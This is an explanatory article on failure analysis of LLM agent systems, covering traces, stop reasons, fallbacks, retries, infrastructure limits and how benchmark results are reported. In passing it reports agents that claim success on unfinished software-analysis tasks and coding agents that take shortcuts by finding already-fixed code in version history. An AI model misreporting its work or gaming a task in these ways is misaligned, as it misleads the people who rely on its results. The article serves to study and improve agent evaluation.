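# Failure analysis of LLM agent systems: trace statistics, verifier disagreements, ablations and over-computation

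## What is an agent system, and what does its trace record?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent system is an LLM together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands or changing a database. Developers use agent systems to repair software, answer customers and analyse scientific data. They compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the results, and usually report only the share of tasks that each system passes. Failure analysis is the study of why a particular run succeeded or failed and which part of the system was responsible.

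An LLM cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so an agent system adds a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a developer's account of building one agent system, describes how this software works. The scaffold sends a request to the model, reads the reply, performs any action the reply specifies, adds the result to the next request and repeats the process.

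Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", which is confusing because the word also refers to the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs an agent on a benchmark, enforces limits, records the run and passes the result on for grading. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) separates the two by timing, with the agent's harness working during the run and the evaluation harness measuring the result afterwards. *AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) separates them by purpose, since the agent's harness shapes behaviour and the evaluation harness measures it. Purpose is the safer test because an evaluation harness also works during the run, for example by hosting the agent's container (an isolated computing environment) and tracking its model calls.

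### A small coding agent

Suppose a calendar library has a function, `days_between`, that returns one day too few whenever the interval includes 29 February. A benchmark turns this bug into a task consisting of a copy of the library, a sentence describing the bug, and hidden tests that a correct repair must pass.

The scaffold puts the task text and descriptions of three tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) into a prompt and sends it to the model. This request is called a model call. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffold runs the tool, appends its output, called the observation, to the conversation, and calls the model again. One model call and the tool runs that follow it make up a step.

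Control flow is the set of rules that determine what runs next, including when to retry, stop, switch method or accept an answer. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a small agent whose control flow consists mostly of responses to four events. A badly formatted reply or an overlong command adds an error message to the conversation, and the loop continues. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches the cost or step limit. Other scaffolds have more elaborate rules. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for biological data analysis, lists responses to errors and decisions about stopping among the main ways scaffolds differ.

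The calendar agent has three such additions:

- A verifier is a component inside the agent system that accepts or rejects its work before submission. This one runs the library's own, visible tests.
- A retry is a repeated attempt at a call, a check or a whole task after an error or rejection. This scaffold allows three attempts at the repair.
- A fallback is a substitute method, model or default answer for when the main path fails. After three rejections, this scaffold asks a second model for a repair in a single call and submits it unchecked.

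A run's termination cause, or stop reason, is the event that ends it, such as a submission, a step limit, a timeout, a crash or a refusal. In this example, the evaluation harness stops any run that lasts ten minutes. The grader, which is the benchmark's own check, then decides whether the agent's submitted work counts as correct. The verifier also runs tests here. Unlike the grader, it can send work back, but its verdict is not part of the score.

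A grader should look at the work itself, not the model's description of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking in its last message. The grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Which component produces each part of the trace

A trace is the ordered record of one run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, observations, errors, stop reason and grade. Other names for it are log, transcript and trajectory. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation. They also ask which component each item came from. An invented trace of the calendar repair, laid out on their scheme, looks like this:

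| Part | Time | Record | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 s | Task text and copy of the library | Benchmark |
| Inputs | 0 s | Prompt, three tools, limit of three attempts | Scaffold |
| Inputs | 0 s | Ten-minute limit | Evaluation harness |
| Execution | 4 s | Tool call: read `calendar.py` | Model |
| Execution | 5 s | Observation: contents of the file | Scaffold (tool) |
| Execution | 31 s | Attempt 1: add a day if the start year is a leap year | Model |
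| Execution | 38 s | 41 of 42 visible tests pass: reject | Scaffold (verifier) |
| Execution | 70 s | Attempt 2: count the days one by one in a loop | Model |
| Execution | 130 s | Tests still running after 60 seconds, error code `timeout`: reject | Scaffold (verifier) |
| Execution | 168 s | Attempt 3: convert both dates to day numbers and subtract | Model |
| Execution | 175 s | 42 of 42 visible tests pass: accept | Scaffold (verifier) |
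| Outputs | 176 s | Submission, stop reason `submitted` | Scaffold |
| Outputs | 190 s | 12 of 12 hidden tests pass: pass | Benchmark (grader), run by the evaluation harness |

Only four of the thirteen lines come from the model.

Real traces are harder to sort. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some benchmarks ship their own scaffolds and that model providers build tool calling into their interfaces, so an analyst may have trouble reconstructing exactly what the model saw. In one evaluation they discuss, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. An analyst who saw only one of those prompts could easily blame the model for behavior that the conflict caused.

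### The same verdict from different runs

Now let the agent attempt the calendar task six times. The trace above is run B.

| Run | Attempts | Error code | Stop reason | Source of final answer | Verifier on final answer | Grader | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | submitted | main model | accept | pass | 9,000 | 41 s |
| B | 3 | `timeout` | submitted | main model | accept | pass | 31,000 | 176 s |
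| C | 3 | none | submitted | fallback model | not run | pass | 36,000 | 205 s |
| D | 1 | none | submitted | main model | accept | fail | 9,000 | 44 s |
| E | 2 | `rate_limit` | time limit | none | not run | fail | 14,000 | 600 s |
| F | 1 | none | submitted | main model | accept | fail | 9,000 | 43 s |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text, and in which providers bill.)

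Runs A, B and C all pass. In A, the first edit was correct. In B, the verifier rejected two bad edits before the third passed. In C, the main model never produced an acceptable repair, and the second model wrote the one that passed.

The failures have even less in common. In D the model treated every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900, a year that only a hidden test covers. In E the model provider was limiting requests, so the scaffold spent most of the ten minutes waiting to retry. In F the repair counted the days correctly but returned 366.0 where the other correct repairs returned 366. The two numbers are equal, and the task did not ask for a particular format, but one badly written hidden test compares answers as text and accepts only "366".

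Three of the six runs passed (50%). Four runs (A, B, C and F) produced a correct repair (67%), but the main model got it right at the first attempt in only two (A and F, or 33%). A leaderboard would report the 50%, and many readers would take it for a measurement of the model. Zhong and Zhu call this an attribution error, in which people attribute a run's success or failure to the model.

D and F have the same entries in every column except running time, which differs by one second, although one repair was wrong and the other right. An analyst has to look at the hidden test itself to tell them apart. This is why Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well as the submission.

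Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which coding agents found a later, already repaired version of the code in its version history. They also report evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and they found faults in half of the tasks on τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. Anthropic describes a correction on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a move to a less restrictive scaffold. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point increase does not measure the grading error alone.

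When there are thousands of traces, nobody reads them all. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests picking out runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, as well as successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. For capability tests, it suggests dealing first with faults in the environment, such as missing tools, because these distort any measurement of the agent.

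### The fields a trace needs

The columns in the table of six runs are close to the minimum that an analyst needs, and evaluators already record several of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes the framework's record of each run, and *inspect_ai.event* describes the individual events. Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers. Its *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* documents a common file format that Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and other coding agents can produce within Harbor. The Go Authors (2026) give a fuller list of the format's fields in their Go version.

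| Field | In Inspect | In ATIF |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt number | Number of the repeat run, and a list of errors that led to a retry | No dedicated field |
| Error code | Error entries for the run, each model call and each tool call | No dedicated field |
| Stop reason | The limit that halted the run, such as time, tokens or messages | No dedicated field |
| Source of final answer | List of substitute models used during the run | Model name at each step |
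| Verifier verdict | Possible as an intermediate score | No dedicated field |
| Grader verdict | Scores | No dedicated field |
| Tokens | Usage by model | Usage by step and in total |
| Time | Total time and working time | Timestamps |

ATIF has free-form "extra" fields where a developer could put the missing items, but two developers may well put them in different places or leave them out. Neither format reliably records the source of the final answer. Inspect's list of substitute models covers every model call in the run, including calls made for grading, so an entry there does not prove that the substitute wrote the answer. An ATIF trace would include the name of the second model in run C, but if the fallback had been a stored default answer, an analyst would have to infer that from the steps.

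Recording both total time and working time is useful for runs like E, which took 600 seconds in total. Inspect's working time excludes most waiting on rate limits and retries, so it would be a small fraction of that total.

A trace can have every field filled in and still contain wrong entries, because the scaffold writes much of the record about itself. Joshi proposes that each turn must end with exactly one recorded reason. A turn here runs from the message that starts the work until the scaffold hands back control. Joshi also lists ways software breaks this rule or records the wrong reason. For example, code that handles an error locally may store the turn as "completed", which makes the history look healthy. Joshi's own scaffold stored a reply as complete although the connection had closed without the usual finish signal. The scaffold failed 14 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, including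 the one on how a turn ends. This is one developer's assessment of one program and gives no error rate for others, but it is a reason to check a recorded stop reason against the events just before it.

### Four kinds of evidence and one distinction

Trace statistics are counts and rates over many runs, such as the number of retries or the share of runs that end at a time limit.

Disagreement cases are runs where two judges of the same work (verifier, grader or human) give different verdicts, as in D and F. They reveal false accepts, where a judge passes wrong work, and false rejects, where a judge fails correct work.

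A structural ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component and reruns the system. It is most informative as an equal-budget comparison, in which the simpler system can use as many tokens, attempts or dollars as the complex one.

Over-computation means steps, calls or tokens beyond what the result needed, such as twenty more rounds of testing after a repair was finished.

Analysts can also replay a run by restoring it at an intermediate point and continuing from there, usually with one thing changed, to see whether a suspect event changed the outcome.

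All of this evidence helps separate the claim that a system scores higher from the claim that the component its developers credit is the reason. A benchmark score tends to blur the two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H (here, the scaffold). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models under the standard scaffold. But the two scaffolds differ in their tools, context handling and execution, so the difference could come from any of these or from a combination.

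The same problem arises with a single addition. Suppose the calendar agent's developer starts with a plain loop that submits its first answer, then adds the verifier, and passes on a set of 1,000 tasks rise from 400 to 460. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A gain of 6 points is 2.7 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the new system probably does score higher. But the verifier did not arrive alone. Each rejection now buys another attempt, and a third rejection brings in a second model. The old loop, with the same extra attempts and the same second model, might have passed those 60 tasks too.

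## Which part of the system ended the run and produced the answer?

An analyst first checks the trace for the termination cause and the source of the final answer. The calendar agent's developer needs the source of the 60 extra passing answers before crediting them to the verifier, since the main model may have written most of them and the second model the rest. The termination cause matters because a run that ended when a machine ran out of memory provides little evidence about the model's ability to repair code.

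Eight termination causes cover most runs, and each leaves more than one suspect.

| Termination cause | Last events in the trace | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The model calls the submit tool | The model treated the work as finished, so the grade is a fair test of that work if the grader is sound |
| Premature stop | The model submits or stops calling tools with the task unfinished and budget left | The model gave up or mistook a partial result for success, or the scaffold accepted an ordinary message as final |
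| Step or token limit | The scaffold halts the run at a preset count | The model made too little progress, the tools did not work, or the limit was too low |
| Timeout | The clock runs out, often during a command or a wait | The method, the machine or the model provider was slow |
| Memory kill | The container dies in the middle of a command | The evaluation harness set a tight limit, or the model chose a method that needs a lot of memory |
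| Unparseable output | The scaffold rejects a reply, often several in a row | The model could not follow the scaffold's format, or the format was needlessly strict |
| Provider error | An error code arrives in place of a reply | Little about the model's reasoning; the scaffold's error handling decides what happens next |
| Refusal | The model declines, or the provider's filter blocks the request | The safety rules of the model or provider applied, rightly or wrongly |

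### Stops that look like the model's choice

A submission gives the best grounds for judging the model, but the scaffold can influence even that. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one web-search task run under two scaffolds with the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), the same search tools and live web access. The question led from an Olympic football record to a team, its head coach, the coach's old school and the school's current headmistress. Under the original scaffold of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, the run ended after three of the 20 allowed steps with the answer "I do not know". The last search result had already named the coach, and one more page would have identified the school.

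The words "I do not know" came from BFCL's prompt, which told the model to reply with them if it did not know the answer. BFCL's scaffold also treats any plain-text reply as final. The UniACE scaffold accepts an answer only through a special tool call, and its prompt includes a worked example of a multi-step search. With UniACE, the model found the right name in five steps in one variant and eight in another. The two scaffolds also differ in how they store earlier steps and report errors, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Still, an analyst who saw only the BFCL trace would probably have concluded that the model gives up easily.

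Other runs stop early because the model reports success before the task is done. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gave agents 35 tasks, each of which required installing a program-analysis tool and running it on a real software project. Some agents stopped once the tool had printed its version number or analysed a toy file. Mini-SWE-Agent with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 reported success on every task in all three repetitions, but a manual check of one repetition confirmed success on only 57% of the tasks. The model made the mistake in these cases, and the scaffold had no output check that could have caught it.

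Unparseable output is usually a joint failure of the model and the system that requires a particular format. AgentVerse, which runs several copies of a model as a team, begins by asking the model for a list of team members in a fixed format. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, ran it with Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and sorted its failures into wrong answers and format errors, in which the system never reached an answer. Format errors made up 52.89% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and 57.44% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The share was 22.34% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but the percentages for that benchmark add up to 102%, so at least one of them is wrong. Huang and colleagues chose this case because AgentVerse did unusually badly with smaller models, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

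The same model can score much higher with a different action format. When Zhu and colleagues replaced text-formatted actions with structured tool calls on AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Their reading of the traces suggests that most of the rise came from fewer parsing failures.

Bouzenia and colleagues sorted 182 failed runs by cause and found that 42 failed because the scaffold could not parse the model's replies. These replies caused half of the failures in one scaffold, ExecutionAgent, mainly because DeepSeek-V3.2 often returned empty text there. That model completed 57% of the tasks in ExecutionAgent and 91% in AnalysisAgent, which lets the model reason freely and uses a second model call to turn the plan into a command. AnalysisAgent also has stages and a final check that ExecutionAgent lacks, so it is unknown how much of the difference is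 due to formatting.

### Limits and unfinished work

Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the failures of four models. "Iteration limit exceeded", the label for runs that reached their step limit, made up 32.4% of the labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. One failed run can have several labels, so these figures are not shares of runs. Zhu and colleagues take these figures as a sign that both models are weak at ending long tasks.

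The label for how a run ended does not identify the underlying cause, as one of their own case studies shows. The task was to name the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent correctly identified China and then tried one Forbes page after another, but the site blocked its requests. At step 20, the limit, it gave the only name supported by an article it could read, which was wrong. In a second run with stored copies of the relevant pages, the same model and scaffold reached the right answer in five steps. The first run would have received the same label if the pages had been accessible and the model had searched aimlessly.

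Huang and colleagues ran OWL, another multi-agent system, on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and attributed 45.0% of its failures to errors in tool use and 36.7% to wrong final answers. They recommend better handling of tools by agents and more stable tools, so the 45.0% probably includes both agents misusing tools and tools failing.

When a limit ends a coding run, the evaluator must decide what to do with the edited files. The strictest option is to ignore them. Bouzenia and colleagues interrupted every task that reached 120 cycles, $2 or five hours and marked it as failed. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a run that reaches a limit in the institute's Inspect framework exits early without an error and still gets a score, though nearly always "incorrect". A scaffold can also submit the current state of the files automatically, as if the model had called the submit tool.

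The same run can pass or fail depending on the rule. In run B of the calendar agent, the model made its third and correct edit at 168 seconds, and the verifier accepted it at 175. If the evaluation harness had stopped the run at 170 seconds, run B would have failed under the strict rule but passed with automatic submission, because the file already contained the right code. Both grades are reasonable, since the strict rule measures whether the agent finished in time and automatic submission measures whether its files were correct when time ran out.

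If a scaffold records both kinds of ending as `submitted`, an analyst cannot separate the repairs that the model declared finished from those that the limit interrupted. Two fields would prevent this, one for the event that ended the run and one for the component that made the submission. A comparison between systems also needs the same submission rule for both, since automatic submission can only add passes and a reader would attribute them to a better agent.

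### Answers that no agent produced

With automatic submission, the model at least wrote the work. In other runs the final answer comes from a script.

Who&When is a public collection of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Researchers use it to test methods for finding the agent that caused a failure. People labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from teams that a manager agent assembled for each task.

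In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs end after the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator's call to its model to update its record of progress. The block appeared in the log as HTTP 400, which normally means a malformed request. The orchestrator crashed, and the experiment script then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that none of the agents had given.

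A text search of all 184 runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied the final answer. In those 25 runs, human annotators named the orchestrator in 4 and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in 21.

The 21 labels may still be correct, because the web surfer may have made a serious mistake long before the crash, and nobody knows how many of these runs would have recovered without the filter. Who&When contains only failures, so 45% is not Magentic-One's overall crash rate. But each label must name an agent, so it cannot record the event that ended the run. Wang and colleagues point out that a method could do well on this benchmark by learning to blame the web surfer for a provider's error. A developer who trusted that method would then try to improve the web surfer. Their finding about the crashes is more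 reliable than the rest of their study because it comes from a fixed search rule that anyone can repeat, whereas the rest relies on a language model's annotations of about half of the Who&When runs.

A message from the surrounding software can also enter in the middle of a run and look like model output. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) used Claude Sonnet to turn 300 medical abstracts into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The software called the model through a command-line program and cached each reply for reuse if the same prompt came up again. Midway through the study, the program printed a notice that the session had reached its usage limit. The cache accepted any non-empty text, so it stored the notice as the model's answer and served it for 1,123 prompts.

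Two builds produced graphs with no extracted facts, but their summary statistics looked normal. One was about to enter an experiment measuring how much two builds from the same documents differ. The empty graph would have counted as complete disagreement, and Choudhary would have reported the model as less consistent than it was. A guard caught the problem by blocking the save of an empty graph from a non-empty collection.

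That guard works only for total failure. While preparing the preprint, Choudhary found another 13 replies, among 4,403 calls, that were refusals by the provider's content filter. The software treated each one as an empty result, so the graph lost the facts from that block of text but otherwise looked fine. The software had a list of suspicious messages, but Choudhary had written it for usage limits. The refusals made up 0.3% of calls and probably changed little here. Counting identical replies to different prompts would have made the larger incident easy to find in the trace, without knowing the wording of the message in advance.

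### When the machine is too small

Crashes and out-of-memory kills depend on the computer that runs the agent, and evaluators seldom report its size. Anthropic wrote *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

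The cause was how the cluster enforced memory and processor limits. Each container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, above which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench recommends one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both, so the system killed any container that briefly exceeded its recommended memory. The official leaderboard used a provider that lets containers exceed the recommended figure briefly.

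Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01).

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% (down 3.7 points) | Up about 2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
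| From 3x to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% (down 1.6 points) | Up almost 4 points |

If every crash avoided between 1x and 3x had turned into a pass, success would have risen by 3.7 points. The actual change was smaller and could be chance. It was smaller because most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, according to Anthropic's data. The additional memory made the runs more stable without making the tasks noticeably easier.

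Above 3x, avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the almost 4-point rise in success. More than half of the rise must come from runs that would have failed at 3x without an infrastructure error. With more memory, the agent could install large libraries, start memory-intensive processes and run heavy test suites, so methods that previously could not succeed began to work. At that point the benchmark is measuring a different ability, which is how well an agent uses a large machine.

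A memory kill can result from both the model's approach and the machine's limits, as in the task `bn-fit-modify`, which requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its own code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library and finish. An evaluator who calls the first outcome an infrastructure error is right about what killed the run, but the model could have chosen an approach that needed less memory.

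The threefold allowance is specific to Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. The effect was in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It also recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental kills but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

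In August 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench applied this method in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose settings that did not affect the results, including a flat eight-hour time limit. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output token limit.

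We can learn more about the model from those two causes than from a memory kill, but the second still depends partly on a setting. Claude Sonnet 5, which used far more tokens than Claude Opus 5, sometimes exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not turned on an option that raises the limit to 128,000 tokens, and they think it might have helped.

### How much of a score can a fallback supply?

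The calendar agent's second model is an overt fallback. Its contribution is simple to calculate if the trace records when it ran. Let *f* be the share of runs in which the fallback wrote the answer, *p* its pass rate on those runs, and *q* the main path's pass rate on all the others. The score is then

score = (1 − f) × q + f × p.

The fallback contributes *f* × *p* to the score, where *f* is the share of cases in which it ran and *p* is its pass rate in those cases. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, a fallback that ran in 2% of cases can account for at most 2 percentage points. In the six calendar runs, the fallback ran once and passed, so it contributed 17 of the 50 points, the most it could from one run.

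In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained models that answer questions about images to insert short checkable statements into their reasoning, such as a claim that a picture contains three red objects. A verifier compares each statement with the image and with earlier statements. If it finds a contradiction, the system returns to the last consistent point and tries again, up to three times. Once the retries run out, the system looks for an answer in the unfinished reasoning. If there is none, it asks the base model directly, without any checking, and flags the reply "FALLBACK".

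The system ran out of retries on 2.1% of questions in GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and on 4.7% in VCR, which tests common-sense reasoning about film scenes. Cheng and colleagues compare the full system with a version that had the same training but no verifier or backtracking. The figures below are for their 13-billion-parameter model and assume that the same fallback rates apply to it.

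| Benchmark | Without checking | Full system | Gain | Most the fallback can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 64.8% | 69.4% | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| VCR | 68.5% | 71.4% | 2.9 points | 4.7 points |

On GQA, at least 2.5 points of the gain must come from something other than the fallback. On VCR, the upper bound on the fallback's contribution is larger than the gain, so the bound alone can't rule out that the fallback produced all of it.

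The fallback probably did not produce the whole 2.9-point gain. The version without checking also answered the questions on which the full system fell back, and presumably got some of them right, so the fallback adds to the gain only by the amount it does better on those questions. They make up 4.7% of the total, so its pass rate on them would have to be 62 percentage points higher to produce the whole gain (2.9 / 4.7 ≈ 0.62). The base model scores only 60.3% on VCR as a whole, against 68.5% for the version without checking, so such a large lead on the hardest questions is hard to believe. Cheng and colleagues could settle the matter by reporting accuracy on the questions where the retries ran out. This doesn't show that the verifier's judgment produced the gain, because extra attempts alone may have helped on the other questions.

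The system also has fallbacks that are harder to notice. The verifier uses an object detector to locate the part of the image a statement describes. When the detector fails, which happens for 6.2% of the objects named, the verifier uses an average over the whole image instead. When the model writes a malformed statement, the system skips the check. The rates for these fallbacks can't be used directly in the formula because they are per object or per statement, while the score is per question. If a question involved five objects and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one detector failure would be 1 − 0.938⁵, or about 27%. Bounding the score requires counting the questions in which at least one fallback ran.

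### How to report these runs

Evaluators sometimes drop runs that the infrastructure ended, which seems fair to the model but can create a false gain. Suppose crashes ended 10 of the calendar agent's 1,000 runs with the plain loop and 58 of its 1,000 runs with the verifier. That is plausible, since runs with the verifier last longer and have more chances to crash. If every run counts, the scores are 40.0% and 46.0%, a difference of 6 points. Without the crashed runs, they become 400/990 = 40.4% and 460/942 = 48.8%, a difference of 8.4 points, although no more tasks passed. Dropping the crashed runs would be harmless if they had the same chance of passing as the rest, but Anthropic's results between 1x and 3x suggest that their chance is often much lower.

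Counting the 58 crashes as failures is safer for the headline score, but it is misleading if someone then describes all the failures as reasoning errors. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report runs ended by the harness separately from agent errors. The version with the verifier would then have 460 passes, 58 crashes and 482 other failures. From these counts, a reader can work out that the score without crashes would be between 46.0%, if all 58 runs had failed, and 51.8%, if all had passed.

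The same applies to studies of failure causes. Bouzenia and colleagues state that the 182 failures they sorted into categories exclude infrastructure crashes and runs with missing logs. Their reported success rates imply about 300 failures among the 560 runs they checked by hand, so about 120 failures have no category. The 34 runs that exhausted their time or budget are 19% of the sorted failures, but their share of all failures could be quite different.

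Rerunning crashed tasks is often the best remedy, provided that the evaluator sets the rule for reruns in advance and applies it to every system. Rerunning only the failures after seeing the grades gives a system extra attempts. Terminal-Bench has a similar rule for changes to the benchmark. New tasks, tools or resource limits require new runs, a repaired grader requires only regrading the existing runs, and a change to the documentation leaves the old results valid.

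Refusals should count as failures in the headline score, because the user does not get the work done, but they should also be reported separately. Benchmark maintainers may also drop a task that provokes too many refusals to be useful. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because of refusals, removing them for all models and recording the removal in a public list of changes.

The report should also break down passes by the component that wrote the answer. For the six calendar runs, it would list two passes from the main model and one from the second model.

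## Is a gain anything more than extra attempts and extra compute?

Even if the breakdown shows that the calendar agent's main model wrote all 60 extra passing repairs, the extra attempts that came with the verifier could still account for all of them.

### Which retries give another chance at the answer?

Developers use the word "retry" for several operations, and only some of them help the model get the task right.

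| What the system repeats | Example in the calendar agent | Another chance at the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed connection | The provider returns a rate-limit error and the scaffold resends the request | No, if the model had not yet replied |
| Tool call | Reading `calendar.py` fails and the scaffold reads it again | No, if the call is identical; possibly, if the model sees the error and writes a new call |
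| Flaky check | The scaffold reruns the visible tests on the same repair | No new answer, but another chance of acceptance for the old one |
| Whole task | The model writes another repair | Yes |

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a connection drops halfway through a reply, or the scaffold discards a reply it cannot parse, repeating the call gives the model a second attempt. If the log lists both cases as "connection retry", readers can't tell that the model had an extra attempt.

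A flaky check can give different results on the same work, for example when the machine is slow. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of the builds on unchanged code, and about 68% of those builds changed their outcome. The rate for all builds is probably much lower, since developers tend to rerun the ones they suspect.

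Rerunning a flaky check until it passes helps wrong work more than correct work. Suppose the calendar library's visible tests try a few random dates. A wrong repair passes 10% of the time, when the dates happen to miss the bug, and a correct repair fails 10% of the time because of occasional timeouts. If the scaffold runs the tests up to five times and accepts the first pass, it almost always accepts the correct repair, but it also accepts the wrong one 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Jarmak calls this best-of-n selection against the infrastructure's own noise. If the scaffold records only the last run, the result looks like an ordinary pass in the trace. An evaluator who reruns a flaky grader until it passes adds the lucky passes directly to the score.

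Jarmak's remedy is to record each run of a check in its own entry, along with the environment and the versions of the work and the check. Unless the check demonstrably ran on the work in question, the entry should read "indeterminate", and the evaluator should repeat the check without rejecting the work.

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies strict rules of this kind. In this benchmark, coding agents write checkers, programs that scan source code for a particular type of security flaw. After an infrastructure failure, the agent gets at most two more attempts, which are logged under the original run, so the run still counts once. If the agent has already produced its checker, any repeated verification must use that same checker. An LLM judges part of the work, and its first valid decision stands even if the score is low.

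While building the benchmark, He and colleagues used a much looser rule. They allowed up to three attempts at each candidate task, with a person revising the prompt after each failure. They stopped at the first pass and dropped any task that never passed. All 300 tasks in the benchmark therefore have a passing run from this stage, yet the 21 combinations of model and scaffold scored later passed only 32.3% on average, and the best passed 45.3%. The difference does not measure retries alone, because the human help and the different set-up explain part of it. He and colleagues keep the two sets of runs separate, but someone who found only the 300 passing traces could badly overestimate these agents.

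### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

This is also the system's pass rate if it always identifies and submits a correct attempt when it has one, but I do not assume that real verifiers are this reliable.

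 With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 87.5%, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

Using a benchmark's average accuracy as *p* predicts too large a gain. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Three attempts raise the easy half to 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% and the hard half to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, or 63.5% overall, whereas *p* = 0.5 predicts 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The easy tasks had little room to improve, and three attempts still usually fail on the hard ones. Any mixture of difficulties has this effect, because each further attempt adds less than the one before.

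The formula's error can be large in practice. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model scored 76.5% with one attempt, from which the formula predicts 99.9% with five. In fact, at least one of five samples was correct on only 85.2% of questions. A majority vote over five samples, which a real system could use, scored 78.4% and used about five times as many tokens as one attempt.

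Retries could also explain the calendar agent's whole gain. Suppose that, of the 1,000 tasks, the main model always solves 320, solves another 160 half of the time, and never solves the remaining 520. On average, one attempt per task would pass 320 + 80 = 400 tasks, and three attempts would pass 320 + 160 × 0.875 = 460. These totals match the old and new systems' scores, and the verifier's only role in this calculation is to stop at a correct repair.

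I

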